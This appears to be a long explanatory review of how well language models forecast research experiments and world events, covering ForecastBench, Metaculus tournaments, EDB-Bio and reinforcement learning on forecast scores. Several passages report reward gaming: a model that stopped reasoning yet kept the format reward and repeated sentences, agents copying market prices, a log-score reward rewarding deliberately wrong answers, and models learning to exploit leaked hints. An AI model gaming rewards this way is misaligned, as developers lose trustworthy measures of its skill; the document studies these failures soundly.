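Mule and colleagues use 25% as the score for guessing, but 50% is a fairer baseline because a model can give the same answer in both orders without knowing any machine learning. Relative to 50%, Qwen3-8B has a skill of 54% and GPT-5 a skill of 22%. Some of the benefit of training may come from learning to ignore the order in which each pair is presented. Wen and colleagues could be too harsh in describing untrained models as no better than random guessing. If GPT-4.1 had contradicted itself on a quarter of the pairs, its score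 of 52% would mean that it was right on 69% of the others.

A forecaster could also do well by always choosing the newer idea, because leaderboards tend to improve over time and authors usually report that their own method wins. Neither study reports how accurate this rule would be, though both teams looked for signs of it. Wen and colleagues found similar accuracy whether the newer or the older idea had won. Mule and colleagues found that nearly all of their trained models favoured newer ideas on the pairs with the largest performance gaps.

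The two studies also tested their models on other pairs:

| Test pairs | Best model trained on idea pairs | Model without this training |
|---|---|---|
| 869 pairs from language-processing leaderboards | Qwen3-8B, 77.1% | GPT-5, 61.1% |
| 705 pairs from other fields, 2024 or later | Qwen3-8B, 49.1% | GPT-5, 46.0% |
| Wen and colleagues' main test | GPT-4.1, 77.0% | GPT-4.1, about 52% |
| The same source, tested by Mule and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, 67.5% | Qwen3-8B, 20.1% |

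Qwen3-8B's large lead over GPT-5 almost disappeared on recent pairs from other fields. For their main test, Mule and colleagues split the ideas within each period rather than by date, so the model had learned from results from the same years and often the same leaderboards. An agent forecasting a new experiment wouldn't have that advantage. But the test on other fields changed several things at once and included pairs with very close results, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from the dates. The result on Wen and colleagues' pairs is better evidence that some of what the model learned transfers.

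Mule and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train models to explain their choices, with a reward for the right answer and a smaller one for following the format. One version stopped reasoning partway through training but kept receiving the format reward. When they penalized short responses, it repeated three or four sentences before answering. Another often justified its choice by saying an idea was more recent, even when the descriptions did not indicate the date. Both versions still scored over 70%, so a reward for correct predictions did not ensure sound explanations.

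### Unpublished experiments

Wen and colleagues compared their system with 25 language-processing researchers on 45 pairs. The system got 29 right, and the majority vote of five researchers got 22. The sample is small, and random guessing would get at least 29 right about 4% of the time.

The forecasting system also predicted results for unpublished projects, which rules out leakage. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each of 35 new ideas, about half of them from an AI system. This produced 33 comparisons between a new idea and an existing baseline method. The forecasting system got 21 right (63.6%), and random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time. Always choosing the baseline would have scored the same if the new ideas lost 21 of the 33 comparisons.

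In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test that is closer to what research agents do from day to day. They used records of 2,653 experiments that each changed part of a reference system, such as its training data or optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters). Claude Opus 5 predicted how much each change would improve the benchmark score, with or without records of earlier experiments on the same system.

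The comparison included two standard statistical methods with access to the same records. One, nearest-neighbour regression, predicts from the results of the most similar past experiments. The other, ridge regression, fits a weighted formula to all of them. Neither is a trivial forecaster, because both learn from past results. The average errors were:

| Type of experiment | Claude Opus 5, no records | Better statistical method | Claude Opus 5 with records | Skill with records, relative to that method |
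|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small language model (bits per byte) | 0.0293 | 0.0258 | 0.0203 | 21% |
| Training a diffusion model (bits per byte) | 0.0195 | 0.0158 | 0.0088 | 44% |
| Teaching a model mathematics (percentage points) | 1.58 | 1.11 | 0.91 | 18% |
| Teaching a model to code (percentage points) | 5.98 | 5.02 | 4.17 | 17% |
| Making a model run faster (tokens per second) | 13.19 | 12.73 | 1.34 | 89% |

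Without records, Claude Opus 5 had larger errors than the better statistical method on all five. Like GPT-4 with survey effects, it still ranked the changes fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.51 between predicted and actual gains. With records, the correlation rose to 0.77.

Records from other systems also helped, but less. In a separate test on five language-model training set-ups, they raised Claude's average rank correlation from 0.63 to 0.73, compared with 0.36 for nearest-neighbour regression. One of the changes tested was a variant of the Muon optimizer. Nearest-neighbour regression predicted a gain of 0.018 bits per byte because similar changes had mostly helped on other systems. But this system already used Muon, and the change made it worse by 0.036. Even without records, Claude predicted that the change would make it worse by 0.035.

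These forecasts could save an agent a lot of computing time. In one test, Claude had to choose three of 16 candidate experiments. With records from the same system, it lost an average of 58% less gain from missing the best candidate.

Access to records mattered more than the choice of model. On one of the systems, Wang and colleagues tested 13 language models, whose rank correlations ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them, so even the weakest model with records beat the strongest without. Raising a model's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest improved its correlation only slightly, from 0.61 to 0.65. An agent's forecast-based reward could therefore rise sharply just because it had accumulated more results from the same system. To compare two agents' judgment, developers would have to give both the same records. A statistical method trained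 on those records would be a better baseline than a coin flip.

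## How well calibrated models are on forecasts of world events

Most tests of how well models forecast experiments are recent one-off studies, and few require models to give probabilities. The record for world events is longer. Since 2024, models have given probabilities for elections, share prices and wars before anyone knew the outcomes, so no result could leak into their training data. This record also shows that a model can score well without knowing the subject, by copying someone else's forecast.

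### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) launched in 2024, has 500 yes-or-no questions per round. Half are market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. Software generates the other half, the dataset questions, from regularly updated series such as share prices and economic statistics. A market question might be whether a government will fall by June, and a dataset question whether a share price will be higher in a month than today. According to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the scores, the system collects new questions and outcomes every night.

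The human baseline comes from superforecasters, people with proven records of accurate forecasting. In July 2024, 39 of them answered one round of questions, and FRI compares each AI system with their median forecast.

Scores appear on a scale called the Brier Index:

$$\text{Brier Index}=100\times\left(1-\sqrt{\text{adjusted Brier score}}\right)$$

A perfect forecaster gets 100, and someone who always says 50% gets 50. The adjustment is needed because the entrants answer different questions, some of them harder than others. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, an analysis published under a pseudonym, traces how it works for market questions. ForecastBench subtracts the market price's Brier score on the entrant's questions, then adds the price's average Brier score on all market questions. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on their 57 resolved market questions, where the market scored 0.1003.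 With an overall market average of 0.0769, their adjusted score is

$$0.0830-0.1003+0.0769=0.0596$$

which gives an index of 75.6.

The same forecasts had an index of 80.3 in April 2026. The index fell because the market's average error on the whole pool of questions rose by more than a third, so index values from different dates can't be compared.

### From the 2024 launch to a claim of parity

Soon after the launch, superforecasters ranked first and the median forecast of the general public ranked second, ahead of every model. By the October 2025 update, the public had fallen to 22nd place. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had an adjusted Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. FRI extended the trend and expected models to match the superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028.

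In July 2026, a little earlier than expected, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to combine them. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. AI systems had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May.

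FRI tested whether each system's accuracy differed from the superforecasters'. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. The data are consistent with equal accuracy, or with a modest gap in either direction. FRI describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI outperforming people.

By November 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, described AI forecasters as equal to or better than top humans on traditional questions. FRI planned to collect new superforecaster forecasts that autumn, which would allow a much more direct comparison.

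### Is the human baseline fair?

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected within days in *Not So Fast*, which points out that the AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts date from July 2024. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research from the earlier Good Judgment Project found that teams do better than individuals.

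FRI had already acknowledged that its comparison becomes less reliable with time. The difficulty adjustment is meant to make scores on old and new questions comparable. Dominus found no sign that the mix of questions favored the humans, since reweighting for it changed their lead over the market only from 0.0173 to 0.0179. The small sample of 57 resolved market questions is a bigger problem. The 95% interval for the humans' lead runs from 0.002 to 0.035, so the human standard is uncertain no matter how many questions the AI systems answer.

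Repeated testing also favours the AI systems. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one forecaster notes that with enough systems and rounds, one will eventually pass the human score by chance. But a reader of FRI's October 2025 announcement complained that comparing a single model with the median of a crowd is unfair to the model. This applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models' forecasts.

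Good Judgment also questions the topics. FRI values market questions because they often require judgment about one-off events, but one of its examples is whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster could largely answer from a climate database. Doing well on such questions may show diligence with data more than political judgment, though that diligence could also be useful in a research agent.

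### Scoring well by copying a market price

ForecastBench gives entrants the market price for every market question, taken ten days before the forecasts are due. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given. Good Judgment asks whether the top systems are forecasting or mostly repeating market prices.

Dominus calculated what an entrant would score by submitting the price unchanged. ForecastBench also runs its own simple models on the same questions with and without the price, which shows how much of their score depends on it. The skill figures below follow from the index values:

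| Forecaster | Brier Index, market questions | Adjusted Brier score | Skill relative to always 50% | Skill relative to copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50.0 | 0.250 | 0% | −196% |
| ForecastBench's models, no price | 51.5 | 0.235 | 6% | −178% |
| ForecastBench's models, with price | 68.1 | 0.102 | 59% | −20% |
| Copying the price | 70.9 | 0.085 | 66% | 0% |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 | 0.060 | 76% | 29% |
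| Cassi | 76.6 | 0.055 | 78% | 35% |

ForecastBench's own models barely beat a constant forecast of 50% when they aren't given the market price. They appear skilled when given the price, but they would have scored better by submitting it unchanged. These models lack the search tools that competitors use, so the top systems probably depend less on the price.

Dominus then tested all 527 entrants with at least 50 resolved market questions. After a correction for running so many tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. The test used ForecastBench's adjustment, which relies on the market price on the day forecasts were due. This is a slightly harder standard than the price entrants were shown, from ten days earlier, which the article says they lost to. On the 3,175 questions with both prices, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older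 one 0.0843. An entrant that copied the older price exactly would therefore have trailed by about 0.008 on average, and with enough questions it would have been rated significantly worse than the market. A test against the older price would probably find fewer entrants significantly worse and might find some significantly better. Even so, 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard scored no better than copying the older price would.

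Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. Without the correction, their leads have p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus considers the uncorrected tests fair because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. This argument is good for the superforecasters, whom FRI chose as the baseline in advance, but weaker for Cassi, because FRI singled out Cassi's system for scoring well on many of the same questions.

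Under a proper scoring rule, an agent that copies the market price is not cheating if it has no better information, because the price is then its honest belief. Under the reward 1 − (*p* − *θ*)², always saying 50% would score 0.75 on average, copying the price about 0.92, and matching Cassi about 0.95, so copying achieves about 85% of Cassi's gain over always saying 50%. A developer who saw an agent's reward rise from 0.75 to 0.92 could not tell whether it had learned to forecast or to copy the price.

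Subtracting the market's own score, as Nechepurenko and Shuvalov do, removes most of this reward. But if the developer subtracts the score of a ten-day-old price, an agent that can look up today's price can still earn about 0.008 per question by copying it. That is more than a third of Cassi's measured lead over the market.

Dominus notes that two good forecasters should often agree, so a forecast close to the market price does not prove that the model copied it. People also used the price, and one superforecaster wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right. Distinguishing copying from independent agreement would require withholding the price, blocking searches for it, and checking how accurate the forecasts remain.

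The *Financial Times* ran a related test on US interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment's summary, the AI system matched the market, and its explanations described heavy reliance on market-based trackers. Superforecasters beat the market, partly by giving a September 2025 rate cut a 100% chance when the market-implied chance was in the low 90s. On that decision, their extra confidence improved their Brier score by less than 0.01.

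### Metaculus's bots and professionals

Metaculus, a public forecasting site, runs tournaments that compare AI bots with professional forecasters it selects for their track records. Unlike ForecastBench, it collects new human forecasts for each comparison. It also hides them from the bots, although a bot may find a market price for a similar question elsewhere. In a survey after the second quarter of 2025, 7 of 19 bot makers said their bots looked for such forecasts.

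For a yes-or-no event that happens, the score is

$$100\times\ln\frac{\text{bot team's probability}}{\text{professional team's probability}}$$

The score compares the probabilities that the bot team and the professionals gave to the actual result. If the bots gave it 60% and the professionals 75%, the bots score −22. A score of zero means the two teams were equally accurate. The bot team's forecast is usually the median of ten bots' forecasts, and Metaculus picks those bots by their results on separate questions.

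| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% interval | Typical probability for the actual result, relative to the professionals' |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 11% lower |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 9% lower |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 16% lower |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 1% lower |
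| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | not significant (*p* = 0.94) | 0.3% lower |

Metaculus reported that in mid-2025, all ten professionals beat every bot. Less than a year later, the gap between the professional and bot teams had nearly disappeared. The newest source, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published in December, reports that four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer, compared with nine in the spring.

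The bots may have improved less steadily than the table suggests. The first two tournaments had only yes-or-no questions, and the bots did especially badly on the multiple-choice and numerical questions that followed. By spring 2026, they were 3.5 points ahead of the professionals on numerical questions, which are especially relevant to experiments, but there were too few of these questions to draw a firm conclusion.

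An AI system also won the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, an open contest for people and bots, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In July, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* noted that Metaculus users had given this a 15% chance. Luck can play a large part in who wins a single contest with hundreds of entrants, so the comparison between teams is better evidence.

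### Calibration, apart from accuracy

None of these headline scores separates calibration from discrimination. The clearest measurement of calibration comes from Metaculus, which applied a standard correction to bots' forecasts from two quarters of its tournaments. The correction moves all probabilities along one fitted curve, so it can fix systematic overconfidence but adds no knowledge about any event. It improved the bots' Brier score on yes-or-no questions by 0.016 on average. Only 20% of those questions resolved "yes" in the second quarter of 2025, so always forecasting 20% would have scored 0.16 that quarter. Miscalibration therefore added about a tenth of that baseline score to the bots' error.

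One bot maker found that its bot predicted "yes" too readily, so the maker stopped submitting forecasts above 50%. This was a mistake, because bots that answered those questions overtook it. Another maker reported that models tend to answer in steps of 5 or 10 percentage points. If an event has a true chance of 1%, forecasting 5% adds only 0.0016 to the expected Brier score, but it lowers the expected score on Metaculus's logarithmic scale by 2.5 points, twice the bot team's average deficit in spring 2026.

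Newer AI agents are still sometimes too sure of their reasoning, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen. The professionals may be overconfident too. In spring 2026 they outscored the bots on 64% of questions but barely won overall because, as Metaculus found, many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. A few confident mistakes by the professionals could produce this pattern under a logarithmic score, though Metaculus did not test for that.

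If events that a market prices at 20% happen about 20% of the time, a forecaster can also be well calibrated by copying the price, without knowing how reliable their own judgment is. Good calibration on ForecastBench's market questions therefore gives little assurance that a model will be well calibrated about a new experiment.

### Tests on past questions

Live tournaments are slow. ForecastBench, for example, waits 50 days before ranking a new entrant on its main leaderboard. Developers therefore often test on questions that have already resolved, using a model that stopped training before the outcome and a search tool restricted to older pages. This is much faster and also supplies questions for training models to forecast, but even a small leak of information about the outcomes can change which model scores higher in a close comparison.

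An AI system called AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 on two past rounds of ForecastBench, compared with 0.111 for superforecasters (lower is better). Its developers found leaked information in 1.65% of search results. If leaks revealed the answers to 3% of the questions, and the system would otherwise have scored 0.111 on those, the leaks would account for its whole lead. The developers also tested the system on 64 live questions, but considered the sample too small to distinguish its performance from the market's.

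Calibration corrections can also make a comparison unfair. Phan and colleagues claimed in 2024 that their system beat the Metaculus crowd on 177 past questions, scoring 0.0934 to the crowd's 0.0952 (lower is better). Before they corrected its calibration, the system had scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd, and they did not correct the crowd's forecasts in the same way. Another researcher tested the system on different questions and could not reproduce the result.

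Search tools can leak answers even with a date filter, because websites update old pages and search engines sometimes record the wrong date. Models also can't reliably ignore what they already know when told to. The choice of questions can give away answers too. If a test from 2026 uses only resolved questions and includes "Will this volcano erupt before 2035?", the answer must be yes, because a "no" could not be settled until 2035.

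### What carries over to experiments

The tournaments show that current AI systems can turn scattered evidence into probabilities about as accurate as those of very good human forecasters. An AI research agent also needs this ability, but would have to use it without much of the help available for world events.

Most experiments have no market price. A few have crowd forecasts, such as those on the Social Science Prediction Platform, but there is no market on whether a new optimizer will beat the old one by 0.02 bits per byte. Without a price, an agent lacks the easiest way to score well and a source of information that even superforecasters used. ForecastBench's simple models scored 51.5 without the price, so the scores of systems that had it are a poor guide to how well an agent would forecast its own experiments.

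Experiments also often lack a long series of past results. A model can use decades of data to estimate how often a share price rises over a month, but a new experiment may have no close precedent. An agent that makes many small changes to one system is an exception because it builds up its own record of results. Wang and colleagues found that such records helped Claude Opus 5 a great deal.

News also helps with forecasting world events. As an election approaches, polls and reports narrow the possible outcomes, and half the market questions on ForecastBench have a price within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%. News rarely helps with forecasting experiments, because there is usually little evidence about the result until someone runs the experiment. An agent could therefore have a worse Brier score on experiments than on world events even if its judgment were equally good.

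Predicting the result of most experiments also means making a conditional forecast, which is a forecast of what will happen if we make a change, compared with leaving things alone. Astral Codex Ten reports that when FRI tested conditional forecasts around late 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. FRI's researchers expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new test. Conditional questions about world events are also difficult because a background cause can affect both the condition and the outcome. For example, if share prices tend to fall after one party wins, the cause may be a recession that also helped it win. In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so a background cause like this can't systematically produce the difference between groups.

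Experiments also make it easier to tell how much better a forecaster could have done. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models of sports results and film revenues by only 3% to 6%. It is hard to tell whether the markets were close to the limit of what anyone could predict, because an election or a football match happens only once. Researchers can repeat many experiments, especially those run on computers, and measure how much the results vary by chance. They can then subtract that noise from a forecaster's error, as Vivalt did for the economics trials.

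## Training models on forecast scores

Developers can try out a forecast-based reward without running new experiments. They take questions with known answers, hide the answers from the model, and train it on the scores of its forecasts. In the studies below, someone other than the model chose the questions, so it couldn't raise its reward by picking easy ones.

### Weighing biological evidence

The closest of these studies to scientific research comes from Igoe and colleagues at Edison Scientific, a company in San Francisco. Their benchmark, EDB-Bio, contains 96,000 training hypotheses, a third from each of three fields:

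- Drug responses: does a drug raise or lower the activity of a gene in a cancer cell line?
- Gene knockouts: does a cancer cell line need a particular gene in order to grow?
- Genetic associations: does a DNA variant shift a human trait in a stated direction?

The model reads up to 16 results from related experiments and states a probability that a hidden experiment supports a hypothesis. One hypothesis is that encorafenib, a melanoma drug, raises the activity of the gene LINC00342 in a stomach cancer cell line. Among the related results, the drug lowered the gene's activity in a lung cancer line and raised it by a similar amount in a skin cancer line. The hidden experiment found an increase, so the hypothesis counts as true.

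The table gives results on 6,000 test hypotheses. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random true hypothesis above a random false one, and calibration error is the average gap between the model's stated probabilities and how often the hypotheses are true. The Ibis0 models are Igoe and colleagues' trained versions of Qwen3, an open model with 30 billion parameters.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Skill relative to always 0.5 | AUROC | Calibration error | Brier score after rescaling |
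|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 0.334 | −33% | 0.661 | 0.310 | 0.232 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0.297 | −19% | 0.704 | 0.270 | 0.215 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | −15% | 0.737 | 0.260 | 0.206 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | −11% | 0.752 | 0.239 | 0.200 |
| Ibis0, Brier reward, no reasoning | 0.193 | 23% | 0.773 | 0.032 | 0.192 |
| Ibis0, Brier reward, with reasoning | 0.207 | 17% | 0.733 | 0.033 | 0.206 |
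| Ibis0 classifier, log score | 0.177 | 29% | 0.820 | 0.066 | 0.171 |

The Brier scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were significantly worse than that of always predicting 0.5. Their probabilities were mostly too low. This may be partly because half of the hypotheses in EDB-Bio hold by design, whereas only about 9% of the original drug-response measurements were significant, so a model that starts from a realistic base rate would be too pessimistic. Consistent with this, Claude Opus 5 did worse on drug responses (0.338) than on genetic associations (0.202), which come from a catalogue of mostly positive findings. But telling the models to start from 0.5 improved their calibration only modestly and made their rankings worse.

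### What the training improved

Two versions of Ibis0 learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Their reward was 1 minus the squared error, 1 − (*p* − *θ*)², and they were the best calibrated. The third version, the classifier, gives a probability directly instead of writing it as text. It learned from the log score without reinforcement learning and had the best Brier score and AUROC.

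Once developers know the answer to a yes-or-no question, they can calculate the score that every possible probability would have earned, so they can train a model on the answers directly. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) recommends reinforcement learning when only the outcome of the chosen action is visible. This applies to an AI research agent deciding what to test, because it never sees the results of the experiments it doesn't choose.

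Much of the improvement came from learning how high or low to set the probabilities. The last column of the table shows the scores after a simple calibration correction, similar to the one Metaculus applied to its bots. For Qwen3, this correction achieves 73% of the improvement from reinforcement learning without reasoning, and 91% with reasoning. It also brings Claude Opus 5's score to 0.200, close to the 0.193 of the best version trained on the Brier reward. The correction requires known answers from the same field, so developers can't apply it to a completely new kind of experiment.

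Training also improved discrimination, especially in the classifier, but a good score doesn't always require much knowledge of biology. Igoe and colleagues trained a standard statistical model on the drug-response data using only measurements and counts, without the names of the drugs, genes or cell lines. It scored 0.221, compared with 0.215 for Ibis0 without reasoning and 0.206 for the classifier. Its improvement over always forecasting 0.5 was 84% as large as that Ibis0 version's and 67% as large as the classifier's.

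Some of the classifier's success on genetic associations may also come from near-copies of the answers. Before seeing any evidence, it gave the right answer a probability of 0.73 on average. People often inherit neighbouring DNA variants together, so a variant in the training data can reveal the result for its neighbour. Also, 53% of the test associations appeared as evidence in the training data. Removing the test hypotheses with such overlaps changed the three Ibis0 models' overall Brier scores by at most 0.005, but this check didn't cover neighbouring variants.

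Igoe and colleagues also measured how much each new result changed a model's belief. Untrained Qwen3 without reasoning overreacted, with changes about eight times larger than the outcomes justified. After training on the Brier reward, the changes were close to the right size. The classifier had the best Brier score but still overreacted by a factor of about 2.4, so a good final forecast doesn't guarantee sensible responses to individual results.

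### Forecasting in an unseen field

To test transfer, Igoe and colleagues trained classifiers on two fields and tested each on the third. The last two columns show how much of the benefit of training on all three fields remained, using the reliability and resolution parts of the Brier score:

| Field left out | Untrained Qwen3 | Trained on the other two | Trained on all three | Calibration gain kept | Discrimination gain kept |
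|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug responses | 0.363 | 0.254 | 0.206 | 86% | 10% |
| Gene knockouts | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.171 | 64% | 0.4% |
| Genetic associations | 0.351 | 0.299 | 0.154 | 58% | −7% |

The classifiers' calibration largely transferred to new fields, but they did not get better at telling which hypotheses would hold. Gene knockouts were the only subject on which a classifier beat a constant forecast of 0.5.

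Even the transfer of calibration may be less useful than it looks. Igoe and colleagues point out that in every field half of the hypotheses hold, which may explain the transfer. A model that has learned that about half of hypotheses are true will seem well calibrated wherever that is the case, but its probabilities would be far too high in a field where only 10% hold. The researchers tested transfer only with classifiers, so we don't know whether the models trained on the Brier reward would behave the same way.

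### From forecasts to the choice of experiment

Good probabilities can help a model choose what to test next. Expected information gain is how much an experiment's result is expected to reduce uncertainty about a hypothesis. For a belief *p*, the uncertainty in bits is the entropy

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 1 when *p* is 0.5 and 0 when the model is certain. For each candidate experiment, the method has four steps:

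1. Ibis0 gives the probability *r* that the experiment will support the hypothesis it directly tests, which may differ from the target hypothesis.
2. A second model, trained on 180,000 real experiments and their results, writes one supportive result and one unsupportive result.
3. Ibis0 states its belief in the target hypothesis after reading each result. Call these beliefs *p*₊ and *p*₋.
4. Software calculates the expected information gain:

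$$\text{EIG}=H(p)-\big[\,r\,H(p_+)+(1-r)\,H(p_-)\,\big]$$

The experiment with the highest value runs next. If *p* and *r* are both 0.5, an experiment that would move the belief to 0.8 or 0.2 has an expected gain of 0.28 bits, while one that would move it only to 0.55 or 0.45 has an expected gain of 0.007 bits.

In the test, each "experiment" was a hidden result from the evidence for a hypothesis. The first experiment this method chose yielded 0.155 bits on average. That was about 2.5 times the 0.062 bits that the best model yielded when simply asked to pick the most informative experiment. Random choice yielded 0.023 bits.

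This comparison favours Ibis0 because the researchers measured the gain using the Ibis0 classifier's probabilities, which also guided the choice of experiments. An experiment can change those probabilities a lot without being very informative, especially since the classifier shifts them too much. When the researchers instead tracked how quickly the probability of the right answer rose, the method needed 30–40% fewer experiments than random choice but was only slightly better than asking Claude Opus 5.

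When the researchers simply asked Ibis0 to pick an experiment, the version trained on the Brier reward without reasoning did no better than the other models. Training it to forecast improved its choice of experiments only when software calculated the information gain. Developers who reward forecasts therefore can't assume that their agents will also choose better experiments, which is one reason to consider rewarding information gain itself.

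### Training on world events

Questions about world events are much easier to collect than experiments. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket and another 100,000 that software generated. The model read news headlines from before the forecast date, and its reward was minus the squared error of its forecast. Combining seven of the trained model's forecasts gave a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the original model and 0.202 for OpenAI's o1. The market scored 0.151, so training closed about 40% of the gap to the market.

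*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also trained the model to search for evidence. Its agent, built on the open model GLM-4.5-Air, forecast 1,028 Polymarket events on several dates before each resolved. Its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on one set of later questions and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. These scores are higher because they add up the squared errors for every possible answer, and many questions had more than two. Relative to giving every answer the same probability, the agent's skill rose from 5% to 19% on the first set and from 10% to 22% on the second.

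An agent like this can lose points by failing to find useful evidence or by misjudging what it finds. Ye and colleagues tested these two skills separately by swapping which model collected the evidence and which made the forecast, and found that training had improved both. A forecast-based reward could likewise teach a research agent to search the literature better, which would be useful even if its judgment of the evidence didn't improve.

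Models can also train on events as they happen, so they can't know the answers in advance. In *FutureWorld* (2026), agents learned from newly resolved questions for eight days in a row and became better at forecasting a fixed set of 500 questions.

### When a proper score still produces overconfidence

Turtel and colleagues also found serious side effects. When they trained the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method, 39% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. In one answer, the model gave a probability of 100% "unless I'm missing something".

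The Brier score itself rewards honest forecasts, so it was not at fault. In GRPO, the model answers the same question several times, and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. The standard version also divides each answer's difference from that average by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which can undo the incentive for honesty.

Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the model's answers all lie close to 0.9. Raising an answer by a tiny amount *ε* improves its score by about 0.2*ε* if the event happens and worsens it by about 1.8*ε* if it does not. These effects cancel on average, because 0.9 × 0.2 equals 0.1 × 1.8. But the group's scores are nine times as spread out when the event does not happen, so dividing by the spread makes the upward and downward pushes equally strong. Since the event is nine times as likely to happen as not, training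 keeps pushing the answer towards 1.

This is much the same incentive as a reward for being right, which *Narrow Decision Models* also predicts will produce overconfidence. Ye and colleagues prove that with more than two possible answers, the division can distort the probabilities in other ways, such as by making them too cautious. In their experiments, it worsened the probability scores but hardly changed how often the model's top answer was right. A developer who tracked only accuracy would probably miss the problem.

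Removing the division reduced the share of extreme forecasts in Turtel and colleagues' model from 39% to 8%. But the model then sometimes mixed Chinese and English or wrote gibberish. Penalties made such text less common but didn't eliminate it. The researchers also showed the model each question only once, because on a second pass it tended to memorize the outcomes instead of learning to forecast.

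### Rewarding right answers and honest confidence

A model sometimes has to come up with an answer as well as say how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined the two in one reward:

$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *q* is the model's stated confidence. If the model has a chance *a* of being right, its expected reward is highest when it honestly states *q* = *a*, and that reward is *a*². The model therefore gains by finding better answers and by stating its confidence honestly. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, adding a Brier score to a reward for correctness improves both accuracy and calibration.

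The log score would work less well here. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a model could then deliberately give wrong answers with almost no confidence. If *R* were *c* plus the log score (using natural logarithms), an honest model that is right half the time would average −0.19, while one that gives an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence would get 0. A model with less than about a 65% chance of being right would get a higher average reward by answering wrongly on purpose.

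Even the Brier version rewards a model very little for improving on hard questions. Raising its chance of being right from 5% to 10% increases its expected reward by only 0.0075. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that this reward alone discouraged exploration on hard questions, possibly because the gain is so small. Rewarding accuracy alone hurt calibration, so they used the Brier version and added one point for each correct answer. The same improvement then increases the expected reward by 0.0575.

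Chandak and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 questions that software wrote from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. The model became competitive with much larger commercial models, and its calibration also improved on benchmarks outside forecasting. But over 40% of the questions the software first selected gave away information about the answer. Training with these hints left in made the model worse at forecasting, possibly because it learned to look for hints.

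### How many results the reward needs

A single result is weak evidence about whether a forecast was good. Suppose an experiment has a 70% chance of success, and one forecaster says 0.7 while another says 0.6:

| Result | Chance | Penalty for 0.7 | Penalty for 0.6 | Advantage of saying 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 70% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Failure | 30% | 0.49 | 0.36 | −0.13 |

The better forecaster's average advantage is 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01, but the advantage has a standard deviation of 0.092 from one experiment to the next. After ten such experiments, the worse forecaster is still ahead 35% of the time. For the expected advantage to equal two standard errors, the number of results must be

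$$n=\left(\frac{2\times 0.092}{0.01}\right)^2\approx 340$$

Even then, the measured advantage falls below two standard errors about half the time by chance. Smaller mistakes take many more results to detect, about 1,300 to tell 0.65 from 0.7 and about 8,400 to tell 0.68 from 0.7.

Asking the model for more forecasts of the same experiment doesn't help, because they are all scored against the same result. This also applies to the repeated forecasts in Ye and colleagues' training. Rerunning the experiment helps only if the outcome varies between runs. If a 70% forecast reflects doubt about whether a method works at all, every rerun may give the same result.

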